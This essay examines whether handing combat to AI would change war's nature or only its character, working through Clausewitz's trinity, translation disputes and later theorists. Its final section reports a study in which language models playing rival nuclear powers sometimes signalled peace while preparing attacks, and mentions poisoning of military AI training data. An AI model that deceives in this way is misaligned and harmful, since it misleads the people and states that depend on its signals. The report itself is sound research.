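# Would delegating combat to AI change the nature of war or only its character?

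## What Clausewitz meant by war and its trinity

Strategic theorists commonly distinguish the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is whatever makes something a war, and the usual answer is violence, a clash of wills and a political purpose. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place, with the weapons, organisations and customs they have. Muskets, aircraft and nuclear missiles changed war's character. Most theorists hold that its nature stayed the same, though some dispute that it is fixed. Armed forces now delegate more and more of the fighting to artificial intelligence, and theorists disagree about whether this will change only war's character or its nature as well.

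Writers on this question mostly use the vocabulary of Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought in the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Hugh Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Clausewitz’s Definition of War and its Limits*, counts at least twenty times that Clausewitz saw combat, and mentions a bayonet wound to the head in 1813. Clausewitz never finished his major work, which was published after he died, in 1832–34. Some of the disputes over what he meant arise because it was still a draft.

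### The definition of war

In *On War*, Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to make an opponent do one's will. Force is the means and imposing one's will is the purpose. The intermediate aim is to disarm the enemy, because an opponent who can still resist need not obey. Clausewitz pictured war as a duel on a larger scale, like two wrestlers each trying to throw the other and so end his resistance.

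For Clausewitz, war is like a duel in that it is always a collision between living forces. Each side responds to what the other does, so neither fully controls what happens. He remarked that war begins with the defender, since there is no war if nobody resists the invader.

This definition excludes much killing, and Smith lists murders, gang fights, riots and massacres among the things Clausewitz left out. For Clausewitz, war had to be a serious means to a serious end, a clash of major interests settled by bloodshed. He mostly had states and their armies in mind. He knew the Spanish guerrilla war against Napoleon well, but did not contemplate insurgents waging a war entirely on their own. Smith thinks he might still have recognised as wars some modern armed struggles in which the fighters have a clear political objective and some central control over their violence.

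The political purpose comes from Clausewitz's best-known claim, that war continues *Politik* by other means. The German word covers both "policy", what a government wants to achieve, and "politics", the wider struggle among people who want different things. Smith takes the claim partly as advice that governments ought to treat war as an instrument of policy, which Clausewitz knew they often did badly.

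### The three tendencies

At the end of his first chapter, Clausewitz summed up his view of war as a trinity of tendencies present in every war: passion (violence, hatred and enmity), chance (the play of probability, in which a commander's talent has room to work) and policy (war's subordination to political purpose and reason). English readers mostly know the passage from one of three translations, by J. J. Graham, by O. J. Matthijs Jolles, and by Michael Howard and Peter Paret. Milevski (2026) quotes all three in *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test*.

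| | Graham (1873) | Jolles (1943) | Howard and Paret (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passion | "hatred and animosity", a "blind instinct" | "hate and enmity", a "blind, natural impulse" | "primordial violence, hatred, and enmity", a "blind natural force" |
| Chance | "a free activity of the soul" | "a free activity of the emotions" | a play in which "the creative spirit is free to roam" |
| Policy | "belongs purely to the reason" | "the province of pure intelligence" | "subject to reason alone" |

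The translators agree that passion is blind. Their wording differs more on chance, but all of them describe an activity of the mind, not mere randomness. Nobody can calculate the outcome of a battle in advance, so the commander has to weigh probabilities, guess and dare, and Clausewitz counted that activity as part of the tendency. (He called it *freie Seelentätigkeit*, which Graham translates literally as "free activity of the soul.") It is therefore an open question whether a program that estimates probabilities very well would preserve this tendency or leave little of it. On policy, Milevski complains that all three translations overstate the purity of reason and so give policy too much weight against the other two tendencies.

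None of the translations is wholly reliable. Melvin (2022), in *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*, considers Howard and Paret the most accessible but finds mistranslations in their text, and reports that several specialists think Jolles more accurate. One discrepancy bears on the dispute over whether war's nature is fixed. Clausewitz opened the trinity passage by comparing war to a chameleon, because it somewhat changes its *nature* (*seine Natur etwas ändert*) in each concrete case. Graham kept "nature" in 1873, but F. N. Maude, who revised Graham in 1908, wrote that war changes its "colour", and Howard and Paret wrote that it adapts its "characteristics". Readers of Howard and Paret, the standard English edition, therefore see a firmer line between nature and character than Clausewitz drew in that sentence.

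Clausewitz called the trinity *wunderlich*, which translators have rendered as "wonderful", "strange", "remarkable" and "paradoxical". According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the translation "paradoxical" is responsible for the common idea that reason, passion and chance must always work against each other.

Clausewitz thought the three tendencies were deeply rooted in war but varied in strength. He would have rejected any theory that ignored one of them or fixed their proportions, and he wanted theory to hover among them like an object suspended between three magnets. Villacres and Bassford (1995), in *Reclaiming the Clausewitzian Trinity*, take the image almost literally. A pendulum swinging among three magnets never settles into a repeating path, and they argue that war is unpredictable for a similar reason. In an earlier essay for Military Strategy Magazine, Smith adds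 that one tendency may dominate a war, or a phase of it, but none ever disappears.

It is less clear whether the three parts of the trinity are equal. According to Holmes, the French thinker Raymond Aron considered policy the commanding principle of the trinity. Colin Fleming, whose book on the trinity Milevski discusses, saw a tension between treating the three as equivalent forces and Clausewitz's separate insistence that war is an instrument of policy. If Aron is right, losing political control over a war would matter far more than losing the soldiers' passions.

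### People, army and government

Clausewitz linked each tendency to a group right after naming them. Passion mainly concerns the people, chance the commander and his army, and policy the government. Smith points out that Clausewitz used the word *mehr* ("more"), so each tendency concerns one group more than the others but does not belong to it alone. Soldiers also feel hatred, and governments have to deal with luck and with their own voters.

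Many readers came to mistake the three groups for the trinity itself. Villacres and Bassford trace the error to Harry Summers, an American colonel whose *On Strategy* (1982) analysed the Vietnam War. Summers defined the trinity as the people, the government and the army, a formula that appealed to an officer corps trying to understand a defeat. Michael Howard's short introduction to Clausewitz may also have helped spread the error. Bassford admits that he used the same shorthand in a book of his own, although he knew better.

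After the Cold War, critics used the shorthand against Clausewitz. The military historian Martin van Creveld argued that Clausewitz's ideas assumed a world in which states wage the wars, and that they were becoming obsolete along with it. He expected "non-trinitarian" wars, in which armed populations would fight each other with no clear line between people and army. Mary Kaldor, known for her work on "new wars", argued from Clausewitz's definition of war instead. She took "we" and "our opponent" to mean states, and concluded that Clausewitzian war was war between states for state interests. Milevski finds the leaps in that reasoning staggering. The critics had some basis for their reading, since Clausewitz wrote mostly about national armies, but neither his definition nor the three tendencies mentions states.

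John Keegan, another critic, had described the war in Bosnia as apolitical, a matter of ethnic hatred alone. Villacres and Bassford replied that Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, needed a new source of legitimacy after Marxism collapsed, and quite rationally exploited an existing hatred. Passion and policy were both at work, whatever one thinks about the condition of the Yugoslav state. Villacres and Bassford also thought that any conflict organised enough to count as war will have some sort of leadership, some fighters and some population behind them, so even Summers's version of the trinity is more defensible than its critics supposed.

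Clausewitz's trinity consists of tendencies, so whether AI changes the nature of war depends on whether hatred, uncertainty and political purpose still shape the fighting after soldiers have left it. If the trinity were people, army and government, replacing the army with machines would remove a third of it and nearly settle the question.

### Friction, coup d'œil and hostility

Friction was Clausewitz's name for everything that makes simple things hard in war. He compared it to the troubles of a traveller who expects two easy stages on a good road, then finds no fresh horses, hilly country and a dark night, and is glad to reach a miserable inn. An army meets such troubles everywhere at once. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment, rain turns a three-hour march into eight, and any one man in a battalion may hold up the rest. Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion were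 the greatest causes of friction. Machines feel neither, but they still get wet, and fog still limits what they can see.

*Coup d'œil*, French for "glance", is a commander's trained ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and correctly. Officers had used the phrase to mean judging ground and timing by sight. Clausewitz extended it to include the mind's quick recognition of a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. He paired it with resolution, the courage to act on that recognition before there is proof.

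He also separated hostile intention, the aim of forcing an opponent to submit, from hostile feeling, the hatred that may accompany it. He based his definition on intention because it is present in every war. Even the wildest hatred includes some intention to harm, he argued, while a government can intend harm with little or no hatred. Yet he thought it an obvious fallacy to see war between civilised states as a purely rational act, since fighting stirs up feeling even where there was little at the start. The English translations blur the distinction a little. Melvin shows that Graham translated the intention as "hostile view" and Maude translated the feeling as "instinctive hostility", which makes it sound like a reflex.

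### Levels of delegation

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold it. A group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed on a similar definition in 2026 for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding that the system can identify its target and cause loss of life. For a time, Britain's defence ministry used a much stricter definition that required the system to understand higher-level intent, which allowed the ministry to announce that it had no such weapons.

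The standard definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and armies have had all of these for decades. If autonomy in this sense were enough to change the nature of war, landmines would already have changed it. So the argument has to be about how much people delegate.

| Level | Example | What people stop contributing |
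|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot at a distant base flies an armed drone and fires its missiles | The attacker's fear for his own life |
| Human approval | An air-defence system picks out an incoming rocket and proposes a shot, which an operator must authorise | Also the judgment that finds and sorts targets |
| Human supervision | A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Also the judgment behind each shot, and any hatred in it |
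| Autonomous weapon | A missile flies off to search for radars and strikes one that it detects | Also the power to hesitate or call off the attack, and so responsibility for the particular strike |
| AI command of operations | Hypothetically, a program given only the order to hold a river line directs hundreds of drones for a week | Also the commander's *coup d'œil*, and responsibility for particular orders |
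| AI decisions about war | Hypothetically, a system authorised in advance answers a detected attack by launching missiles | Also political judgment, leaders' own fear and hatred, and responsibility for choosing to fight |

A supervised gun already counts as autonomous under the American definition, but the sailor's power to stop it justifies keeping the two levels separate.

The losses are less clear-cut than they look in a table. Machines remove fear only from the people they replace on their own side. Someone can still choose targets out of hatred and leave the shooting to software. Responsibility moves up the chain, from the person who pulls a trigger to the one who launched the weapon or instructed the program, and it becomes harder to assign for any single death.

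Delegation seriously challenges Clausewitz's second and third tendencies only in the last two rows, where a machine takes over the general's work and then the government's. Milevski sees almost no foreseeable development that could free strategists from the three forces. His one possible exception is an AI capable of doing strategy, which he thinks could be an alien intelligence.

When people hand the fighting to machines, and perhaps also the decision to fight, are they still waging war in Clausewitz's sense?

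## Where the distinction between war's nature and its character comes from

Many strategists would answer that war's nature is unchanging and only its character changes. They usually credit this view to Clausewitz, though he might well have disagreed with it. It seems to have become standard in American military teaching after a debate in the 1990s about information technology.

### The argument over the fog of war

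Echevarria (2008) writes in *Dueling Natures*, a short opinion piece for the US Army War College, that until the 1990s officers hardly disputed the nature of war. They thought war was violent and chaotic and tended to escalate beyond control. It therefore seemed wise to them to hit the enemy first and keep hitting him until he gave in, and most commanders were frustrated that politicians could not grasp this simple rule.

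In the 1990s, some American defence thinkers came to believe that a "Revolution in Military Affairs" was under way. One school among them argued that information technology would transform war's nature, because at least one side would face little or no uncertainty. They thought an army that could see all its enemy's forces and movements would lift the "fog of war", making war one-sided and something governments could use reliably and at low risk. Opponents of this school replied that no technology, however revolutionary, could change war's nature.

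The armed services had money at stake. Airpower enthusiasts mostly held that the new technology was changing the essence of war. Advocates of land and sea power insisted that war's nature was permanent, so the country would still need large reserves to guard against uncertainty. If war had become one-sided, Congress could have cut those reserves.

The two sides soon compromised by splitting the concept into an unchanging "nature" and a "character" that changed often with weapons and techniques. The enthusiasts could still announce a revolution, but only in war's character, and their opponents could still ask for reserves. Echevarria sums up the reasoning: "How could war's nature change? If it did, it would not be war anymore."

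He names nobody who took part, so his account is hard to check, but teaching notes from the US National War College show that instructors were using similar language by 2003. In *An Instructor's Guide to Teaching Clausewitz*, Kass and Bassford (2003) described Clausewitz as a teacher of war's "enduring nature and evolving conduct". They quoted his remark that most intelligence in war is false, and then asked who still wanted to talk about "information dominance" and a "fog-less" battlespace. They added that he was sceptical mainly of battlefield reports and thought a commander needed good knowledge of the enemy's politics and leaders. But their usage was still loose, since the same guide refers to changes that the French Revolution made in "the nature of warfare".

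### Gray and Mewett

Colin Gray, a professor of strategic studies at the University of Reading, stated the doctrine most forcefully. According to *Remembering Colin Gray* in Texas National Security Review, James Mattis, the American defence secretary, quoted him when introducing the 2018 National Defense Strategy and called him "the most near-faultless strategist alive today".

In *How Has War Changed Since the End of the Cold War?*, Gray (2005) argued that the nature of war was the same in the twenty-first century as in the fifth century BC. "If war's nature were to alter," he wrote, "it would become something else." He cited Clausewitz, who stated that all wars are things of the same nature and distinguished war's "objective" nature, which Gray took to be permanent, from its "subjective" nature, which Gray took to change often. The permanence is Gray's inference. In the passage he cites,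 Clausewitz uses the two terms to show that war resembles gambling, first because its outcome is a matter of probabilities and then because it is dangerous and rewards daring.

Gray also worried that careless talk about war's changing nature led people to expect dramatic developments that would never come. The American armed forces were then remaking themselves around information technology, and he predicted that the results would be technically impressive but strategically disappointing. Intelligent enemies would avoid fighting in ways that suited American strengths, and the technology would spread to other countries. He pointed to the fighting in Iraq and asked whether success there needed knowledge and understanding that better information systems could not supply. These warnings are sound whether or not one accepts his definition of war's nature, since an enemy who adapts will spoil a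 general's plans under any definition.

Gray also quoted Clausewitz's judgment that most new developments in war come from changes in society and few from inventions. He admitted that Clausewitz wrote just before industrialisation transformed continental Europe.

Mewett (2014), a military analyst, wrote *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* in response to the New America Foundation, a think tank whose Future of War programme had written of technology driving "changes in the nature of warfare". Mewett argued that warfare is the way people make war and has no enduring nature, whereas war is always violent, interactive and political, and an activity that lacks any of these is not war.

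Mewett also doubted that weapons reshape societies as directly as the programme supposed. The programme had claimed that gunpowder and small standing armies produced absolute monarchy. He asked whether rulers who already wanted more power had instead adopted the weapons and armies that helped them get it.

Gray and Mewett agree on the formula, but they include different things in war's nature. Gray's list includes uncertainty, chance and friction, and he calls the fog of war immutable. Mewett mentions only violence, interaction and politics, and he treats the changing relationship among passion, chance and policy as part of a particular war's character. Suppose a computer system showed one army everything its enemy was doing. Gray would have to say either that this could not happen or that the fighting was no longer war. For Mewett it would still be war, with a very unusual character, as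 long as the enemy fought back. Their definitions therefore lead to different conclusions about an AI that removed chance from combat.

### What Clausewitz wrote about a changing nature

Clausewitz did use "character" in something like the modern sense. One chapter of *On War* concerns the character of modern battle. Another concerns the character of modern war, and discusses Napoleon's luck and boldness, the Spanish insurgency, and the difficulty of conquering an empire as large as Russia. But *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* (Echevarria, 2017) shows from several texts that Clausewitz did not reserve "nature" for what never changes.

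Clausewitz drafted the earliest of these texts in the spring of 1812, when Napoleon was about to invade Russia and required Prussia to supply troops. Clausewitz and several fellow officers resigned their commissions, and he wrote a declaration to explain why. In 1813 he drafted an essay on how to organise a militia, apparently for the Prussian assembly. In both, he and his colleagues declared that the French Revolution had changed the nature of war by increasing enmity and bringing whole peoples into the fighting.

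The 1812 declaration contrasted the "petty" wars that kings had fought in the past with the new struggles between nations. Governments had fought the earlier wars with moderation and caution, often for little more than a diplomatic whim, and the people took part only if pressed into service. The French Revolution aroused warlike passions, and in 1793 the government imposed the *levée en masse*, which put every citizen at the disposal of the state. Enthusiastic citizen-soldiers allowed Napoleon to take greater risks and to try to annihilate opposing armies, whereas earlier generals had manoeuvred them into awkward positions. He could then pursue political aims closer to conquest than to bargaining.

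These documents are weaker evidence than a passage in *On War* would be. Clausewitz wrote them for a group that was pleading for resistance to Napoleon and for a militia, and people in that position may exaggerate how much has changed. But he used similar language in his mature work. In the second chapter of *On War*, which he revised between 1828 and 1830, he called the nature of war *zusammengesetzt* ("composite") and *veränderlich* ("variable"). Echevarria concludes that a variable nature cannot, by definition, be immutable.

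Immediately afterwards, Clausewitz explains that the object of a war varies as much as its political purpose and circumstances do. Gray's followers could reply that he means only that wars differ from one another, which nobody denies. But near the end of *On War*, he also describes change over time. He says that war had undergone important changes in both its nature and its forms because the French Revolution had changed policy in France and the rest of Europe.

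#### The cabinet wars

The most useful precedent for the argument about AI is Clausewitz's treatment of what historians often call the cabinet wars, which eighteenth-century monarchs and ministers fought with professional armies. In the eighth book of *On War* he describes a period when war had become the business of governments and the people hardly took part. Hatred no longer drove the fighting, and governments only feigned it while they negotiated. Friction, exertion and even danger had largely faded. According to Echevarria, Clausewitz thought war's entire nature had changed in a way contrary to its *true* nature.

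If Clausewitz thought war could depart from its true nature, he had two natures in mind. One was the nature that wars had in a given age, which could change, and the other was a standard by which he judged it. Gray's doctrine fits the standard fairly well, but it does not fit what Clausewitz says about actual wars.

Clausewitz's account is poor history. The Seven Years' War (1756–63) reached from North America to Bengal, and by 1762 it had bankrupted almost every major state fighting it. Frederick the Great's history, which Clausewitz could have read, put the battle deaths in Europe at about 853,000. Modern researchers suspect the number is too high, but danger had certainly not faded for the people involved. Echevarria thinks Clausewitz was too harsh partly because he wanted to see the wars of his own time as superior.

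Clausewitz called these conflicts wars, which matters more for the theory. He admitted that they gave his theory more trouble than Napoleon's campaigns because they had few battles for strategy to use, and he eventually suggested that commanders in such wars would have to rely on prudence and common sense. But long before anyone could have sent machines to fight, he still accepted as war a conflict that the population hardly joined and in which governments only pretended to hate each other.

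#### The chameleon

The chameleon sentence also supports Echevarria, because the German word in Clausewitz's *Vom Kriege* means "nature", though most English versions translate it differently. Even Jolles wrote that war changes "somewhat its character", according to a reader's comment on the Zenpundit blog post *Bassford's Dynamic Trinitarianism Part I*.

The translators were not obviously wrong about the sense. On the same page, Clausewitz uses *Natur* for the nature of motives, circumstances and a political tool, so he was hardly treating it as a technical term. Christopher Bassford, in a paper quoted on Zenpundit, takes the chameleon to stand for changes in war's appearance from case to case, and the trinity for the forces that drive those changes. He criticises Howard and Paret for making the trinity sound like another metaphor for the same thing.

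In 2008, Echevarria drew a different lesson from the chameleon image. He argued that a chameleon can change its colours but not its organs, whereas war can change the proportions among hostility, chance and purpose and still remain war. That contrast depends on Howard and Paret's translation, "more than a true chameleon". In the German, war resembles a chameleon because its nature changes, which supports his conclusion more directly than his own argument does.

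But the chameleon sentence supports only part of what Echevarria later claimed. In it, Clausewitz wrote that war's nature changes *somewhat* in *each* case. By 2017, Echevarria was arguing that usually only war's character varies, but that its entire nature occasionally changes. The evidence for such rare, large changes comes from the 1812 declaration and the chapter on the cabinet wars.

### What would follow if the nature were fixed

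Apart from the question of what Clausewitz meant, Echevarria argued in 2008 that the doctrine was illogical. If war's nature really never changed, he thought, it would follow that:

- all wars follow the same pattern and differ only in minor details;
- whatever is true of one war is true of all, so that if one war escalates, every war must;
- people can predict who will win, because the same key factors decide every war;
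- theorists can find a set of rules or principles that applies to all wars.

Few scholars or officers on either side would accept these conclusions. Even those who believe war's nature never changes agree that war is a clash of wills, and such a clash has to fluctuate.

The argument works against the older belief that war by nature escalates, since many wars have not. It works less well against Gray. All chess games have the same rules, but they unfold differently, and nobody can predict the winner from the rules. Gray also counted uncertainty and chance among war's permanent features. If he was right, war's fixed nature is a reason to expect predictions of its outcomes to fail.

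Echevarria then tried to repair the claim that war's nature is unchanging. He suggested that people who make it mean that certain tendencies, such as hostility, chance and purpose, are common to every war. On this view, no single technology can eliminate these tendencies, but their strength fluctuates, sometimes wildly. He admitted that this awkwardly gives war "an unchanging nature that is itself changeable", but he still preferred it to the promise of a war without fog.

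Other readers of Clausewitz have reached much the same position. Herberg-Rothe (2009) adds in *Clausewitz's "Wondrous Trinity" as a Coordinate System of War and Violent Conflict* that ranking the three tendencies in a fixed order contradicts Clausewitz's text. In *No Guarantees When It Comes to War*, published by the Association of the United States Army, the three elements are fixed, but their substance and relationship can change.

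In a 2017 article, Echevarria goes further and argues that changes in war's character can lead to fundamental changes in its nature. In revolutionary France, the government changed who did the fighting, and this changed how much hostility went into the war and what its leaders dared to attempt. He therefore objects to separating the three tendencies from the people, the army and the government. He thinks Clausewitz linked them on purpose, and that theorists who drop the link make the opposite mistake to van Creveld's. If Echevarria is right, replacing soldiers with machines could affect the tendencies themselves, even though the army is not one of them. Frank Hoffman, an American defence analyst, later built on Echevarria's work in writing about AI.

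Some of the disagreement between Echevarria and Mewett is only about words. Both accept that passion, chance and policy are present in every war and that the relationship among the three varies. Mewett calls this varying relationship war's character, while Echevarria calls it war's nature. So they could agree on every fact about a future war and still disagree about whether war's nature had changed.

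### Why evidence cannot settle it alone

Gray calls the permanence of war's nature a "logical and empirical point". It is a logical point, but it is hard to see how it could also be an empirical one. If "nature" means whatever makes something a war, no evidence could show that it had changed. If a historian found an armed conflict with no political purpose, it would not be a counterexample on Mewett's definition, because it would not be a war.

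An opponent of the doctrine can make the opposite mistake by defining war's nature to include the exact mixture of passion, chance and policy. That mixture changes in every war, as the chameleon sentence suggests. Under this definition, AI would change the nature of war, but so would a new general or bad weather.

The claim about AI is worth arguing over only if people say in advance what would count as a change in war's nature. They could reasonably use any of three tests.

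Under the **removal test**, the nature of war changes if one of the three tendencies disappears while people go on fighting. The enthusiasts of the 1990s were in effect claiming to meet this test, since sensors that showed a general everything would have removed chance, at least from his side. The test is hard to meet, because chance remains if there is even a little uncertainty.

The **proportion test** requires only that the balance among the tendencies shift greatly. The French Revolution is the best example, if the 1812 declaration is even roughly right. Passion and policy were both present in the wars of the old monarchies, but after the Revolution passion was far stronger and governments had far larger aims. It is hard to decide how great a shift has to be, and Echevarria's phrase "every now and then" leaves that to the historian's judgment.

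Under the **definition test**, it matters only whether the activity is still war. Two governments might agree to settle a border dispute by having their computers simulate a battle, then hand over the territory according to the result. There are opposing sides and a political purpose, but no violence, so this is not a war. Gray would say that, strictly speaking, war's nature had not changed and the two governments had done something other than war.

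## The case that AI changes only the character of war

Many strategists who write about AI expect it to change how armies fight but not the nature of war. *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), an article urging the United States to transform its armed forces with robots and AI, still calls war's nature "arguably, immutable". Alloui-Cros (2022) gives several arguments for this view in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, and other writers have made stronger versions of some of them.

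### The record of earlier weapons

Alloui-Cros argues that gunpowder and nuclear weapons transformed fighting, but that politics, passion and uncertainty mattered as much afterwards as before. If anything, greater firepower raised the stakes and made leaders' psychology and moral judgment more important, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He sees AI as the next step in a long development, since armies have always tried to strike faster and from further away. AI is new in the number and complexity of the tasks it can automate.

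New weapons also spread. In a 2025 essay for the Hoover Institution, Josef Joffe recalls the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British-led force with Maxim machine guns killed some ten thousand Sudanese and lost 48 of its own. Other armies soon bought machine guns too, and the advantage disappeared.

A closer precedent for AI is the "revolution" in information technology that American officers expected in the 1990s. The military historian Williamson Murray attacked the idea in *Clausewitz Out, Computer In*, published in The National Interest in 1997. He quoted Admiral William Owens, until recently the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, who thought technology might let commanders see and understand everything on the battlefield. Murray believed Owens was repeating the mistake of Vietnam, when Robert McNamara's Pentagon counted enemy dead, captured weapons and bombs dropped,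 but knew very little about the Vietnamese. He wrote that what matters most in war is what is in the enemy's mind. He told of marine generals in the Gulf War looking over a well-stocked Iraqi bunker complex that their side had captured with few casualties. One of them thanked God that the North Vietnamese had not been there.

The war in Iraq after 2003 largely supported his view. Murray (2015) writes in *Technology and War* that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, kept the invasion force small because he largely shared Owens's vision. The Americans destroyed Saddam Hussein's army, but then had to fight an insurgency with too few troops and with intelligence services that did not understand the language or the culture. According to an article in *Military Strategy Magazine*, people increasingly see the revolution of the 1990s as rather mundane thirty years on.

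Murray's argument is better than a list of precedents because it explains why they turned out as they did. An enemy who is losing to a new machine looks for a kind of fighting in which the machine is no use. People can already do this to AI. Protesters in San Francisco found they could strand a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, as Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*. A 2020 Brookings essay predicts that enemies of an army that uses AI will poison the data the AI learns from and use disinformation and subversion against the people whose judgment the army still needs, and that wars may become longer and less decisive.

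Some of the evidence in this literature is about whether new technology wins wars rather than whether it changes their nature. A second Hoover Institution essay cites the historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812 and Hitler's at about 10 in 1941. Dupuy suggested that enemies counter a new technology faster and more cheaply than anyone can develop it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will win wars, but an army could win or lose with AI whether or not war's nature had changed.

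The historical argument does well on the removal test, since none of these weapons rid war of hatred, chance or politics, and on the definition test, since nobody doubts that Omdurman and Iraq were wars. It does worse on the proportion test. If nuclear weapons made political judgment much more important, as Alloui-Cros says, a technology has already shifted the balance among the three tendencies.

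The main premise of this case is that AI resembles earlier weapons. Gunpowder gave generals more force but left them to decide how to use it. AI can also help make that decision, which Alloui-Cros himself calls a very important difference. The computers of the 1990s were more like AI, but they mostly informed commanders rather than suggesting plans. Murray's point about adaptation depends less on the resemblance, because a thinking enemy will look for weaknesses in a program as well as in a human general.

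### AI as an instrument

A simpler argument is that people set the purposes, write the code and choose the war. "Technology is just a tool, not a game changer," Joffe writes. He says Israel used AI to draw up lists of targets in Gaza and dominated technologically, but had not broken the will of Hamas after more than a year. He thinks political will on both sides and pressure from Washington mattered more than the software. *AI Will Change War, But Not in the Way You Think* (Clifford, 2019) expects AI to work mainly as an "enabler". Clifford imagines a system that notices when a surveillance drone will need fuel, picks a safe road for the tanker and has a robot do the refuelling. War would still be violence for a political goal.

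Clausewitz similarly wrote that war has its own grammar but takes its logic from politics. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026), which discusses the recent conflict with Iran, asks whether robots will change the grammar, meaning the practical methods by which people organise and conduct political violence. Robots might change it completely and still serve someone's policy. A column in The Japan Times argues that no algorithm can decide what a nation's war aims should be.

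The tool argument is strongest on the definition test. If a government decides to fight, and for what, then its war has a political purpose and a will behind it, whoever or whatever does the shooting. Policy therefore remains part of war, so the argument also meets the removal test for policy. But it barely addresses chance, because a program could obey perfectly and still take over all of a commander's judgment.

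The weakest of its three premises is "people write the code." Alloui-Cros quotes the computing pioneer Ted Nelson, who said it is both the good news and the bad news that computers follow instructions. That description fits a missile interceptor better than a language model, because engineers train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour, rather than writing the rules it follows when it answers. The Hoover Institution essay that cites Dupuy holds that war's nature never changes, but warns that AI will bring into decisions a separate logic that people cannot understand.

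The opacity of an AI system need not defeat the argument. A king who hired a mercenary captain could not see into the captain's mind either, but the captain was still an instrument of the king's policy.

The argument depends on people keeping control. Alloui-Cros writes that AI does not change war's nature as long as people remain in control and can accept or reject what the machine proposes. He has two kinds of control in mind, over the choice of war and over the conduct of the campaign. A government that chooses its war and then gives a program command of the campaign keeps only the first. That preserves the role of policy, but not the commander's role in dealing with chance.

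So far, armies still seem to rely mostly on human judgment. In *AI, Automation, and War*, Anthony King argues that armed forces mainly use AI to augment that judgment, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. But the decision to go to war may not stay wholly human. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a journal issue about the prospect of AI systems entering into such decisions.

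### What machines leave to people

Alloui-Cros also argues that as AI takes over the calculating, it will become obvious that calculation was never central to war. He expects that people will still have to deal with fear, pain, moral choice and the will to resist, and he calls dissent "the first act of war". So he welcomes machines as partners that give a strategist more options and sharpen his *coup d'œil*. The chess program AlphaZero combined old ideas in ways nobody had thought of, and grandmasters who studied its games became better players. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with chess engines beat grandmasters who also had them.

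The chess tournament no longer supports his argument much, because chess engines are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. But if war is mainly about will and suffering, it may not matter whether humans or machines calculate better.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gives this argument more historical support. It cites Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys explained their empire by fear, honour and interest, and argues that machines will always reflect those motives in the people who send them. Ukraine lost roughly 10,000 drones a month in 2023 and planned to make a million in 2024, while Russia launched drones and rockets at Ukrainian cities and killed dozens of civilians in a single attack. The essay concludes that killing people will remain the object of machine wars, because nothing else affects an enemy's political will so much. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes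 about autonomous weapons, made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that for political reasons people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end.

If they are right, passion survives and the fighting is still war, so the removal and definition tests both favour continuity. The argument depends mainly on the premise that governments give in only when people suffer. Ukraine is weak evidence for this, since hundreds of thousands of soldiers are fighting there alongside the drones. Nobody has yet seen a war in which one side ran out of machines while its population was unharmed.

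Alloui-Cros also concedes something on the proportion test by ending with the claim that war is "first and foremost the realm of passions". This ranks one tendency above the others, which Clausewitz refused to do. If machines take over much of the commander's work, and hatred and suffering make up more of what is left, the balance among the three tendencies has changed a good deal.

### What AI could not do in 2022

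Alloui-Cros also relied on the limits of the AI of his day. He assumed that AI on the battlefield would be narrow, meaning good at a single task, and that making it more flexible would make it worse at each task. He expected enemies to predict its behaviour easily once they understood its rules. He wrote that AI could not conceive of dissent, or compute morale and the will to resist.

The assumption that AI is narrow is out of date. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on military questions, and the best performers, which were general-purpose models, averaged about 95 per cent. Models from the same companies can also play a head of state. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model had to assess the situation, forecast its rival's move, and choose a public signal and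 a private action, which did not have to match. The models sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack. Their instructions made them think about the opponent but did not tell them to deceive.

The models were also not easy to predict. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, so a rival who had studied only the open-ended games would have expected a passive opponent and faced an aggressive one. Still, Payne noticed that the models' "personalities" resembled those of earlier versions in a previous study, which a patient enemy could learn from.

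The evidence on dissent is thin but goes against him. Models in *ARMOR 2025* sometimes refused to answer. The model that refused most often declined fewer than 2% of questions, but refusals tended to cluster in serious matters, such as whom soldiers may attack or how they should treat detainees. These refusals come from training and may be mistakes, so they are hardly conscientious objections, but they show that the models don't always do what they are told.

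As for the will to resist, Payne asked a language model after Russia had invaded Ukraine whether it would invade. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021. It answered "likely" nine times out of ten, partly on the grounds that Vladimir Putin was defensive and sensitive to slights. One correct forecast proves little, but the model was clearly estimating what another person would do and why.

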